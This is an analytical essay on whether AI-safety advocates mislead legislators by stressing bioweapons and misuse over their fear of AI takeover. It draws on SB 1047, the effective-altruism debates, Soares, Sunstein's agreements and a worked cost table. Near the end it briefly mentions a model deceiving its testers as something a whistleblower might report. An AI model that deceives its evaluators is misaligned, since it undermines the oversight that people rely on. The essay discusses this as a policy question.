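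The awkward result is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2. After the correction its p-value was 0.051, just over the usual 0.05 cutoff, so with a slightly different analysis it might have been reported as evidence of distraction. The drop disappeared in Study 3, which was partly an attempt to replicate the earlier results. Study 3 is probably the better guide because it had more participants, and each answered questions about every immediate harm on the list instead of one chosen at random. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that the true effect on Americans could still be a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but probably not much more.

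People have read more into this study than it can support. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an online commentary, concluded from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Participants saw five headlines once, between February and June 2024, which is a weak stand-in for September 2026, when extinction warnings were in the news for weeks. Participants could also rate themselves very worried about every risk, whereas space on a newspaper's front page is limited.

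### Legislators' time

The experiments can't show what happens to legislators' time. A senator may care as much about deepfakes after a briefing on bioweapons as she did before it, but her staff will still have spent the afternoon on bioweapons. Someone would have to compare hearing schedules, staff hours and which bills passed before and after extinction became a popular subject. Even then, it would be hard to know which bills would have passed if it hadn't.

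Events in California count somewhat against the distraction argument. Wiener told Lofgren that the legislature had started the session with more than 50 AI bills and that about 30 were still moving. He listed nine that dealt with problems such as deepfakes, election ads and automated discrimination. He said Sacramento usually considers bills one by one, so nobody expected SB 1047 to cover everything. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed 17 other AI bills, according to Roll Call. A lawyer quoted there said the veto "received all the attention" while those laws dealt with deepfakes, data transparency and labeling. So the catastrophe bill may have dominated the news without stopping the others. But the lawyer's examples didn't include discrimination, which was near the top of Lofgren's list.

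The charge of distraction is more plausible in Congress. Wiener noted that Congress often combines proposals on a subject into one package and had passed almost no major technology laws in decades. If party leaders will allow only one AI package, proposals compete for space in it. But if the main obstacle is opposition from technology companies, the two camps could help each other. Wiener said that several companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting some or all of the bills on present harms.

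### The popular front

Some people in the safety movement drew that conclusion after the veto. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which is close to effective altruism, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should join a "popular front" to support an omnibus AI bill combining SB 1047 with rules on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors. The phrase recalls the alliances that left-wing parties formed against fascism in the 1930s. Dean Ball quoted the question in Hyperdimensional and urged the movement not to join such a front.

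Ball thought such an alliance had already begun to form. Late in the fight over SB 1047, Encode Justice recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill. Ball wrote that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk and that some dismissed the possibility altogether. He said they backed the bill because they disliked AI and wanted anything that would hurt it. He didn't name or quote any of them, so this is one opponent's reading of their motives.

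He objected to the popular front mainly because he feared it would turn the safety movement, which he admired as pro-science and optimistic about technology, into "just another generic left-wing cause." He was less concerned that it would deceive anyone, and he admitted that the alliance might succeed. Critics such as Lofgren should view it more favorably, because an omnibus bill would include protections for the people SB 1047 left out. But such a bill would also make it harder to answer Ball's complaint about large provisions that nobody debates.

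A coalition like this can be ordinary bargaining. Suppose an actors' union and a group worried about AI takeover both lobby for the whole of a bill that fines companies that clone performers' voices and requires tests of frontier models. Neither needs to share the other's fears, because each can see in the text what it is getting. Wiblin proposed this kind of exchange in public, where a union official could have read it.

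The safety group would mislead the union if it claimed that the tests would catch voice cloning, or if it had already decided to give up the voice-cloning fines in the last week of negotiations to win the governor's signature. The union couldn't discover that plan from the bill's text. So allies have a legitimate interest in each other's real priorities, even when they agree on every clause, because priorities are a good guide to which clause someone will drop first.

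If the actors who supported SB 1047 expected anything for themselves, they got a worse deal than Wiblin was proposing. The bill did nothing about digital copies of performers. A separate bill on Wiener's list, AB 1836, covered unauthorized replicas of dead people's voices and likenesses. But actors who doubted catastrophic risk and supported SB 1047 anyway presumably understood what it was for, in which case nobody tricked them. Voters who saw a list of famous names and assumed that the bill protected actors were more likely to be misled. That fits the complaint about borrowed concern quite well, though Ball didn't allege that Encode Justice had said anything false.

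California did not produce the omnibus bill, and SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047. The letter that Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed in September 2026 looks more like a popular front. It openly stated the fear of existential risk, so allies who sign such a letter can hardly claim later that they weren't told about it.

### Effective altruism's two audiences

Critics who suspect that the movement uses other causes as bait have some evidence from its early history. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, Gleiberman (2023) argued that effective altruism had long presented itself to the public and new recruits as a way to fight global poverty, with malaria nets as the standard example, while its leaders and most committed members cared more about AI and existential risk. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, thought vague phrases such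 as "doing good" helped recruits move from one set of priorities to the other, which she called a "credibility bridge."

She followed the movement's online discussions for four years and analyzed 4,836 documents. Some of her evidence is hard to dismiss. Jonas Vollmer, who ran a fundraising group in the movement, wrote in 2018 that it prioritized the long-term future but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities." Oliver Habryka, who helped decide which projects the movement funded, wrote in 2021 that it should keep supporting other causes mainly because dropping them would break "implicit promises" to outsiders.

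Gleiberman found nearly all of her evidence on public websites, and she described the agenda as "hidden in plain sight." One of her examples is Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who told a senator in 2023 that he didn't know what risk AGI posed. By her account, he was already arguing in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the cheapest way to save lives. A senator's staff could have found that argument, but they would have needed a reason to look for it.

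Some effective altruists reply that the ambiguity comes from the idea itself. If the goal is to do as much good as possible with limited resources, a person who thinks no one can influence the far future will buy malaria nets, and a person who thinks AI could kill everyone will work on AI. This is a fair answer to the charge that the two versions contradict each other, since both people are following the same principle. But it doesn't answer Vollmer's remark that the group raised money more easily for one cause while it cared more about another, because he wasn't describing a disagreement among members.

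Gleiberman did not doubt that the members were sincere, and she was studying recruitment and donations, not legislation. Her closest example to misuse framing was a 2022 debate over whether to talk about "longtermism," the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority, or simply about existential risk. The blogger Scott Alexander preferred existential risk because it didn't ask listeners to accept controversial philosophy. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that members should promote several ideas "that we believe" and see which caught on. Gleiberman took this as a sign that the movement chose its message by its effects. She was right, but MacAskill limited the choice to ideas the members believed, and choosing the most persuasive of one's sincere reasons is different from making one up.

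## The charge from inside the AI safety movement

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, the post that prompted the 2023 debate about advisers and bioweapons, Leahy and Gabe argued that people lie whenever they hide their beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false. On this view, someone who gives only sincere reasons can still be lying, even if they mean well and don't feel that they are lying.

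Leahy and Gabe were writing about their own side. They had discussed a pause in AI development with investors, politicians and other people in the safety movement, and too many described the same plan. These people thought stopping progress toward AGI would be best but that nobody could do it, so they would ask for something feasible and avoid saying anything so extreme that people wouldn't listen to them.

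Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's written commitment to have certain safeguards in place before it builds more capable models. Leahy and Gabe said that many people praised these policies much more loudly than they admitted that they would rather see all progress stop. Anyone who openly called for a stop then looked like a crank. People told Leahy and Gabe that they were a minority even among those who worried about AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the extreme position. This seems a better argument than the one about lying, because if discreet colleagues make candid ones look isolated, they do some damage whether or not their discretion counts as lying.

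The two authors also accused these colleagues of "lying for personal gain," meaning influence. A commenter objected that most people wouldn't call it personal gain when an advocate wants influence to save everyone. Another replied that the influence would still serve the advocate's own idea of what is good. That is true, but it applies to nearly everyone in politics.

Gabe defended the broad definition in a follow-up, *on lies and liars*. He counted any "anti-information" as a lie, meaning anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. Under this definition, omission and misdirection can be lies, and a person can lie by accident. Gabe allowed exceptions for bluffing in games, protecting one's private life and misleading a murderer who is looking for one's friend. But he wanted "extremely high standards against lies" when the subject is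 human extinction.

By this definition, the adviser in the opening example is probably lying. Everything she tells the senator's staff about bioweapons is true as far as she knows, but they will likely leave the meeting thinking that she fears bioweapons most. Most people wouldn't call that a lie. The reader who compared second-best policies to a $15 minimum wage also complained that Leahy and Gabe had won half the argument by choosing a loaded word when "mislead" would have been enough. This seems right, because a word that covers both the adviser and someone who invents a casualty estimate does little to distinguish them.

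Another commenter thought the definition should draw on the work of Paul Grice, a philosopher who studied what listeners can reasonably expect a speaker to mention. The commenter takes iron supplements once a week but rarely says so, and people wrongly assume the commenter doesn't take any. This is hardly deceit. If it were, an honest person would have to keep mentioning trivial facts.

But the example works only because nobody cares about the supplements. A senator's staff might care a lot that the woman recommending a bill expects an AI takeover, so appealing to Grice may help her less than it helps the commenter.

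### From emphasis to a false answer

The commenter who had interviewed people in AI policy for a grant review described almost exactly the adviser's situation. The commenter thought that most people who promote rules for frontier models by warning about bioweapons do consider AI-developed bioweapons a real danger within about 15 years. But the commenter guessed that many of them also see a risk of takeover in roughly the same period and worry about it more, and that they talk about bioweapons because that case is easier to defend. The commenter added that some of them would deny this and say they don't know which risk is bigger.

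The commenter didn't consider this lying, and drew the line at a misleading answer to a direct question. It helps to set out what the adviser might do, from the mildest behavior to the worst:

- She mentions takeover but spends nearly the whole meeting on bioweapons.
- She never mentions takeover, and nobody asks.
- A staffer asks about takeover, and she steers the conversation back to the bill.
- A staffer asks, and she gives an answer that makes the risk sound lower than she thinks it is.

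Only the last of these is a lie by the commenter's standard. For Leahy and Gabe, any of them could be a lie, because each could leave the listener with a false belief. The hardest case is steering the conversation back to the bill, since she says nothing false but the staffer has made clear that he wants to know.

The commenter still disliked that advisers who thought AI might transform the world by 2028 were talking to government officials without telling them so. If those advisers were right, nearly everyone in a position to give a serious warning would have chosen not to. But the commenter also admitted to having far less experience with government than the advisers, and had heard secondhand of an effective altruist in Washington who lost standing for speaking openly about AI takeover.

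According to the commenter, advisers also pressed other people to keep quiet. Established advocates worried that newcomers would "poison the well." For example, young enthusiasts might meet congressional staff, propose licensing AI developers, and reveal that they don't know how Congress works. If a respected think tank proposed nearly the same policy six months later, the staff would already associate it with fools. The commenter thought this effect was probably real, but suspected that fear of it pushed everyone toward the same cautious message. If so, advocates were helping to keep the Overton window where it was. The commenter had found at least one exception, an organization that wanted a new group not to coordinate messages with it.

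This kind of pressure is more troubling than one adviser's silence. A senator who hears five expert groups warn about bioweapons might reasonably conclude that all five rank bioweapons first, when they may only have agreed on what was safe to say. However, the evidence for this pressure is one person's impression.

### Jason Matheny's answer to the Senate

The commenter also guessed that many of these advisers would mislead someone who asked them directly, but admitted having "no specific evidence." Another commenter cited the answer Jason Matheny of RAND gave Senator Gary Peters in March 2023 as an example. This commenter first gave the question as how concerned we should be about catastrophic risks from AI, then paraphrased it more closely from the video.

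The official record, *Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2023), shows a messier exchange. Peters mentioned the "apocalyptic, scary stories" about AGI, then asked all three witnesses what risks it posed, how likely it was in the near future and how fast the technology was moving. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs a civil liberties group, left the question of likelihood to others and said the government should deal with current harms first. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that AGI "does not keep me up at night" and that the harms to come were the ones people already faced.

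Matheny spoke last. "I do not know, and I think it is a really hard question," he said. He then turned to measures he thought made sense whether AGI came sooner or later than people expected.

Since his next sentence was about timing, "I do not know" most naturally reads as an answer to how soon AGI might arrive, and it was probably true. He had also said earlier in the hearing that he didn't know whether cyber defenders would keep up with attackers, and he introduced his final answer by joking that these were typically his last words. He never said what the risks of AGI were. That could have been a deliberate evasion, or just a short answer to a multi-part question at the end of a long hearing.

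Matheny had, however, just heard another witness say that AGI was nothing to lose sleep over, and he did not object. One participant in the forum debate argued that his silence signaled agreement, and concluded that he was hiding his view but not lying about it. A senator could have left thinking that none of the three experts was alarmed. Whether that impression was false depends on what Matheny believed in 2023, and his accuser offered only a "best model" of that. His much older argument that reducing existential risk saves lives cheaply doesn't show how dangerous he thought AGI was.

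The rest of his testimony is a clearer example of misuse framing. His opening statement warned of new cyber weapons, disinformation and biological weapons. He told Senator Richard Blumenthal that the potential for misuse was a reason to consider regulation and to be especially careful about releasing language models openly. He touched on something closer to loss of control when he recommended that the government buy only AI systems with safeguards against "misbehaving due to accidents or adversaries," but a listener could easily have missed it.

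The commenter who accused Matheny was unsure whether his answer counted as a lie, and was partly trying to show that the proposed definition of a lie didn't work. The commenter also noted that Matheny had a reputation as one of the more open people in the field. Someone else called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat "I don't know" as a lie, and pointed out that the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a public letter about the danger. The exchange is weak evidence that Matheny deceived anyone, but it does show that a direct question, even from a committee chairman, doesn't reliably get a direct answer.

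### Soares's case against the palatable argument

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, cares less about whether the adviser is lying than about whether her approach works. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that people in AI policy should say what they believe. His test is whether they plainly state what they see as the core problem and how dire they think it is. His example of cowardice is the remark that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons, but only when the speaker thinks the pressing danger is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

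His first claim is that the concern people assume is more palatable often isn't. He described a dinner in late 2024 at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them said only that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. "My worries are much bigger than that," the official replied, and talked about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps beginning within three years.

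This is a good story, but it concerns only one official, whom Soares couldn't name. The early reactions to his book gave him some wider evidence. Of the seven or so national security professionals he and Yudkowsky asked for an endorsement, five praised it strongly. But he also wrote that members of Congress who praised the book in private wouldn't do so in public. That suggests politicians still saw a risk in speaking plainly, and an adviser who needs their votes has to take that risk into account.

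Soares also thinks that softer arguments confuse people. His example is SB 1047. He had advised its drafters, some of them his friends, to be much more explicit that AI threatened extinction. After the veto, one of these friends concluded that the bill had already been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought its message had failed. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the biggest technology companies. Soares thought they were objecting to what they saw as ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry.

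They may have been, but a politician who understood the extinction argument and rejected it could have made the same complaints, and so could one repeating what lobbyists had told him. Soares acknowledged that he and his friend had each read the veto as support for what they already believed, so it couldn't settle the matter.

Soares also argues that talking only about bioweapons can damage an adviser's credibility. If she comes back a year later to say that everyone is going to die, he expects the official to be exasperated. She will also have used up a meeting, and may have led a member of Congress who was starting to worry about takeover to think that experts didn't take it seriously. This seems plausible, particularly for an adviser who meets the same staff repeatedly. It applies much less to one who has mentioned takeover even briefly, because she can remind them of it.

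Finally, Soares argued that a mild remedy for an extreme danger looks "fishy." He asked why people who really believed that everyone would die would propose a bill about annual reports. This is unfair to SB 1047, which went well beyond annual reports. The argument also works only if a staffer already knows what the adviser believes, perhaps from her old blog posts. A staffer who has heard only about bioweapons sees a moderate bill for a serious danger, which isn't odd.

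Soares gives a partial answer to this in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement he wrote with Yudkowsky. He says that people who argue from a concern they consider secondary tend to argue badly. Their arguments don't quite make sense, for the same reasons they consider the concern secondary, and listeners notice. This is probably true of someone who takes up data centers' water use without caring about it. The argument is less convincing for bioweapons, which many of these advocates have studied for years and do fear.

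The supplement also argued that bioterrorism and superintelligence need quite different remedies. Soares and Yudkowsky granted that the remedies overlap somewhat and that advocates can build support by pointing this out. But they doubted that the world would "stumble into an adequate response" to superintelligence while thinking about something else. They had watched friends in policy promote the bioterrorism problem for years and couldn't see that it had done anything to prevent superintelligence. This objection is strongest for people who, like Soares, want to stop the race altogether. Advocates who would be satisfied with testing, incident reports and better security can get much of that by making the bioweapons argument.

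### Replies from people who fear both

Some defenders answer that people in Washington who warn about AI and bioweapons do care about it. An adviser with two sincere fears who describes one of them hasn't invented anything. Soares proposed testing this by asking whether the same people would still say that bioweapons should come first if everyone already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. He bet that they wouldn't, and that they had chosen the subject because they thought it would win support.

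The adviser could fail this test even if her stated reason isn't a pretext. She might believe the risk of bioweapons justifies a law but talk about it mostly because doing so is easier, which would give a misleading picture of her priorities.

Soares had suggested that people stop arguing over whether the chance of disaster was 25% or more than 90% and say that the whole situation was reckless and should stop. Others replied that they couldn't honestly say that. Someone who leaned toward 25% answered that a movement to stop AI could make things much worse in many possible futures. The commenter compared it to the Iranian leftists who were right, in a sense, that the Shah's regime should end, but didn't get what they hoped for. In the 2023 debate, another commenter put the chance of doom at 35% overall, 25% if an executive order paused work on larger models, and 5% if there were a good regulatory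 agency. These were rough guesses, but a person who holds them and asks for an agency isn't hiding a wish for a pause.

The same commenter said that people who campaign for partial cuts in nuclear weapons aren't lying when they don't add that world peace would be better. The comparison works well for someone who omits an ideal policy that everyone would expect her to favor, but less well for the adviser, because far fewer people know what she fears. The commenter partly conceded this. Another participant thought that experts should say clearly that they see a catastrophic risk but needn't all endorse a pause. This participant believed that climate scientists had helped their cause by saying the danger was real, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it. Separating warnings from policy endorsements seems sensible, because an official needs to know what an expert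 thinks might happen but can reasonably get policy ideas from several people.

### Whether a blunter SB 1047 would have done better

One of Soares's critics thought a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. The critic asked who would have switched to supporting it, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the bill, and who probably helped persuade Newsom to veto it, surely wouldn't have. The critic also thought the actual bill would have reduced the risk of takeover, though it fell far short of what one might want.

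Soares replied that he had wanted a bill that named the extinction threat, cited the scientists and industry leaders who had described it, and contained measures designed for it, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled thinking at the time that these changes would make the bill less likely to pass, though he acknowledged that this memory might be hindsight. He expected the benefit to come from a better public conversation. In his view, people had learned from the actual bill that nobody could talk about extinction and be taken seriously, and that annual safety reports would more or less solve the problem.

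Soares and the critic mostly agreed about the vote but disagreed about what else a bill is for. If the aim is to get a useful law this year, the critic has the better case. Soares could still be right about what the public learns from a failed bill, but that would be hard to show, since Cruz and Vance might well have opposed a blunter bill too. Another commenter thought a stronger bill would have been politically impossible, and that no bill would have been better than what happened. An advocate who believes laws against bioweapons are useful in themselves would find this hard to accept.

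The two also disagreed about why officials had become more receptive by 2025. The critic attributed the change almost entirely to better AI models. Soares said that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that people who spoke bluntly had done much to persuade officials since then. His friend who had helped draft SB 1047 was surprised by the praise for the book, but still wasn't sure that candor would have worked for the bill in 2023.

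### Other audiences and other openings

The same critic thought it "obviously false" that people should always describe an issue as they see it, regardless of who is listening. A commenter in another discussion gave a modest example of adapting to an audience, suggesting that policymakers be told AI could cause a national security emergency, because they see little difference between that and the death of everyone on Earth. But a policymaker who hears only that phrase will probably think of China, so the speaker must then explain AI takeover. An adviser who followed this advice would start with something familiar but still disclose what she fears.

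A campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a protest group, tried recruiting people who disliked AI for any reason, expecting them to become concerned about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral argument. It didn't work. The organizers of an 80,000-member Facebook group for artists against generative AI shared PauseAI's material and got no response, and campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The campaigner now thinks extinction should be at the front of everything PauseAI does, even when it is protesting a company's broken promise.

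In 2026 a technology founder new to AI safety argued nearly the opposite on a forum for effective altruists. The founder thought the movement was leading with its least mobilizing message, extinction, and cited a British experiment in which it did worse than every other AI harm at making people willing to act. The founder proposed starting instead with data centers, jobs or the chatbots that children confide in, and letting the public's understanding broaden from there. Allies, the founder wrote openly, needn't share the movement's way of thinking to be useful.

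The campaigner and the founder could both be right. People may be much more willing to sign a petition about a data center than one about extinction, yet not want to join a group whose real subject is extinction.

The founder's argument gives the adviser little support. The founder was discussing how to build public pressure, and praised a three-person team that had used the threat of extinction to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to support AI safety measures. The adviser is addressing a senator's staff, an audience much closer to the one with which the founder thought talking openly about extinction had worked. The founder also did not recommend talking about bioweapons instead. Someone who organizes neighbors against a data center mainly in the hope of slowing superintelligence is also making a case that differs from her main motive, and the neighbors might mind that as much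 as a senator would.

### What an honest answer would sound like

Nobody in these debates defended giving a false answer to a direct question about takeover. The grant reviewer called it "very bad," and Gabe's exceptions for murderers and private life don't come close to covering it. One critic thought Soares was wrong to treat contentious beliefs as obvious, but still said that people asked about AI doom should state their concerns plainly and acknowledge that the listener might not find them obvious.

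They roughly agreed on how to do it. The grant reviewer advised people to work out in advance an honest answer that wouldn't wreck their other commitments. Soares suggested telling a senator what one believes, adding that he needn't agree, offering to explain, and working together in the meantime where interests overlap. In about ten seconds, the adviser could say that she thinks the bioweapons danger alone justifies the bill, but that she worries more about losing control of AI and would be glad to explain why.

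The remaining disagreement is over whether she should say it before anyone asks. Soares thinks she should, and many of his critics would leave that to her judgment. But a staffer who has heard only about bioweapons has little reason to ask about takeover. Peters asked about AGI because he had already heard the scary stories.

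## The defence that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reason

The adviser has a better defence in arguing that the senator's staff don't need to share her fear of an AI takeover to decide whether developers should test their models than in saying that she isn't technically lying. Legislators often vote for the same bill for different reasons. If testing is worth its cost because of bioweapons alone, it's hard to see why her other reason should count against it.

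The theory behind this defence comes mostly from Cass Sunstein. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he asked how people who disagree sharply about basic values manage to share a legal system. He answered that they often agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on the underlying principles. He was writing mainly about judges, though, and the adviser can use only part of his argument.

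### What Sunstein meant

Some supporters of laws that protect endangered species think people have duties to nature, while others want stable ecosystems or hope that an obscure species will provide a medicine. Sunstein called their agreement on the same law an *incompletely theorized agreement*. People who reach this kind of agreement share an outcome and a fairly modest reason for it, but not a general theory of why the outcome is right, and some of them may not have one.

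Judges still give reasons for their rulings. Sunstein wrote in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that when judges disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. A judge might say that an employer can't fire a worker for serving on a jury because employers can't require people to break the law. She doesn't need a theory of labor markets to say so, and a colleague whose views on labor markets are very different from hers can sign the same opinion.

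Sunstein's most detailed example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people wanted the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members ranked them differently. Others wanted it to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had data linking small differences in punishment to crime rates. So the commission gave up on a general theory and started from the average sentences that judges had imposed, giving specific reasons where it departed from them.

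People can also agree on a vague principle while disagreeing about how to apply it. Sunstein noted that legislators have often managed to create regulatory agencies only by requiring that rules be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving other people to decide what that means. Those legislators may disagree about nearly every case. He counted this as incompletely theorized agreement too, but he was more interested in people who agree on how a particular case should be decided.

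Sunstein thought a diverse society could hardly do without such agreements. Courts would never finish their work if they had to revisit the deepest disagreements about religion and justice in every dispute. Leaving those disagreements alone also shows respect, since a court can rule against someone without declaring his most basic beliefs false. Losers then "lose a decision, but not the world," and may win next time. Sunstein also argued that people with little time can't work out a full theory of everything they decide. That reason probably fits Congress best, since a staffer with twenty minutes for a bill on model testing can't settle whether machines could come to have goals of their own.

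Sunstein acknowledged that everyone might agree on what a rule means, and even on adopting it, when the rule is terrible. His example is a ban on work by anyone under twenty. He also acknowledged that the Sentencing Commission may have copied earlier judges' ignorance or prejudice along with their sentences. He thought it appropriate to challenge someone's deep commitments when they rest on a demonstrable error of fact or logic, or when people can't solve a real problem any other way.

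The most important limit for the adviser is that Sunstein's case for avoiding theory applies less to politicians than to judges. He wanted judges to be modest partly because courts lack a democratic mandate. In democratic politics, he wrote, there is "no taboo" on appealing to large theories, and he pointed out that such theories had helped drive the New Deal and the women's movement. Laws can also rest on incompletely theorized agreements, as the endangered species example shows. But a senator, or someone trying to persuade one, has much less reason than a judge to avoid the deeper question.

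He also mentioned in a footnote that members of a court or agency may act strategically to get their own rationale into a decision. He set that problem aside, although it is close to what the adviser's critics complain about.

### Applying the idea to AI

In *Bridging the gap*, Maas and Stix (2021) proposed using Sunstein's idea to settle a quarrel in AI policy. One side worked on near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and the other on long-term ones, such as the possible effects of far more capable AI. Maas and Stix thought the split was partly exaggerated, and they argued that even where it was real, both groups could support many of the same policies.

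One of Maas and Stix's examples is close to the dispute over misuse framing. Some people want researchers to be careful about publishing work that others could abuse because they worry about criminals or misinformation. Others want the same caution because they fear what will happen if developers eventually release very advanced systems openly. Both groups could support a norm that researchers consider misuse before publishing. Maas and Stix also suggested agreements on military AI, disinformation, and protecting people from systems that manipulate what they see.

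In their view, such an agreement makes sense under two conditions. The disagreement has to look intractable, either because nobody can resolve it soon or because there isn't time to try, and people have to share an urgent practical problem. They acknowledged that recommending agreement assumed both conditions held for AI, and that others might dispute this. An opponent of regulation who sees no urgency has no reason to stop arguing about theory and agree to a rule.

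Maas and Stix supported the proposal with historical cases. In 2003, a public argument between two prominent nanotechnology researchers, Drexler and Smalley, left people with a caricature of the field. By contrast, biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed missile defenses helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases suggest that experts have more influence when they cooperate, but they are weaker evidence for agreement without a shared theory. By Maas and Stix's own account, the missile defense scientists succeeded partly by spreading a common understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked.

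Maas and Stix also warned that these agreements can be brittle. People who have never examined their disagreement may not know where their agreement ends, so a new question can unexpectedly divide them. Maas and Stix called such an agreement a stopgap and thought deeper debate would still be necessary in the long run. Settling on one policy too early may also cut off a conversation that would have led everyone to prefer another. The worst result, they thought, would be agreement on a slogan such as "responsible AI development," which would suppress the debate without producing a usable policy.

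The warning about stopgaps is a problem for the adviser, because if everyone puts off the deeper debate until the next bill, it may never happen. Leaving AI takeover out of one meeting may be sensible, but Nate Soares complained that his friends had been promoting the bioterrorism problem for years. Maas and Stix also based their case for cooperation on the influence of a united front, but the grant reviewer worried about that kind of unity, suspecting that advisers were all giving officials the same cautious message.

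### Two agreements with the differences on display

People with opposed views of AI have since reached agreements much like those Maas and Stix recommended. A few weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) for the Foundation for American Innovation. They said they still disagreed about the bill, but proposed that developers tell the public when a model reaches a major new capability, and publish both the goals they train models to follow and their arguments that their models are safe. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers and suggested starting from the version in SB 1047.

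In 2025 Kokotajlo joined a second agreement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. He and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, wrote it with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Nicholas Carlini brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft. Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything a top human can. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. Even so, both groups wanted independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government.

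Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs. They doubted that anyone could combine the two views of AI into a coherent compromise, because each rests on a different account of how technology changes society. Their position closely resembles Sunstein's argument that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reason. They also expected even the easy policies to be very difficult in practice.

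Both agreements support the idea that a policy can be worthwhile under very different forecasts. They give weaker support to misuse framing, because the participants said what they disagreed about.

### A worked example

The stand-alone test weighs a provision's cost against the stated reason alone. As an example, suppose two legislators are considering three clauses. Legislator A counts only the misuse a clause would prevent, and legislator B counts only the loss of control it would prevent. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars a year. "Losses averted" means the size of a possible disaster multiplied by how much the clause lowers its probability, so a clause that cut the yearly chance of a $90 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points would avert $90 million.

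| Clause (invented figures) | Cost | Misuse losses averted | Loss-of-control losses averted | Reason advocates give | Stand-alone test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared clause | 40 | 90 | 60 | Misuse | Passes |
| Joint clause | 100 | 70 | 60 | Both | Passes |
| One-sided clause | 100 | 10 | 150 | Misuse | Fails |

The shared clause is the kind of agreement Sunstein described. A sees a net gain of $50 million and B sees one of $20 million, so both can vote for the clause without discussing whose fear is more realistic. An adviser who talks to A only about misuse has given him a sufficient reason to vote for it.

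The joint clause averts $130 million in losses at a cost of $100 million, but each legislator counts only one of its two benefits, so A sees a net loss of $30 million and B a net loss of $40 million. The clause passes the test because its advocates give both reasons, and the two benefits together cover the cost. A would still vote against it unless he counted more than half of the loss-of-control benefit. Its advocates therefore need to persuade A to take B's fear somewhat seriously, which they can't do without mentioning it. An adviser who left out takeover to seem more sensible would discard nearly half the benefits, and the clause would then also fail the test.

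The one-sided clause fails because its advocates offer A $10 million in benefits for $100 million in costs. It may still be a good law, since if both columns are right, it does twice as much net good as the joint clause, and B has an excellent reason to want it. But A has no such reason, and if he votes for it because of misuse, either he has made a mistake or someone has misled him. He could reasonably vote for it in exchange for B's support on another bill, as long as he knows he is making a trade.

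### Four real clauses

Real figures are much less certain because people dispute the evidence on both risks, but we can still apply the test roughly to some common provisions.

Incident reporting is probably acceptable to both legislators, since one system can cover attacks by users and escapes by models. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue that sharing safety-critical information would help developers manage risks and help policymakers design better-targeted rules. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* makes a related argument for publishing safety practices. People disagree about whether AI could be catastrophic, and disclosure could help officials decide whether to regulate further. The two sides may easily agree to gather information, partly because each expects it to prove its own view right.

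This agreement could break down over the definition of an incident. If the definition covers only harm caused by outside users, B gets very little from the rule. If it also covers every strange thing a model does during testing, A may decide that the rule isn't worth the paperwork.

Whistleblower protection has an even better claim to pass. The same protection covers an employee whether she reports that her company ignored signs that its model could help make a pathogen or signs that the model was deceiving its testers. It places little burden on honest employers, and it has the best record of actual agreement. Ball and Representative Lofgren both liked this part of SB 1047, though they opposed the bill. A law can also limit whom employees may tell, which should ease a skeptic's worry that they will reveal trade secrets because of a far-fetched fear of takeover.

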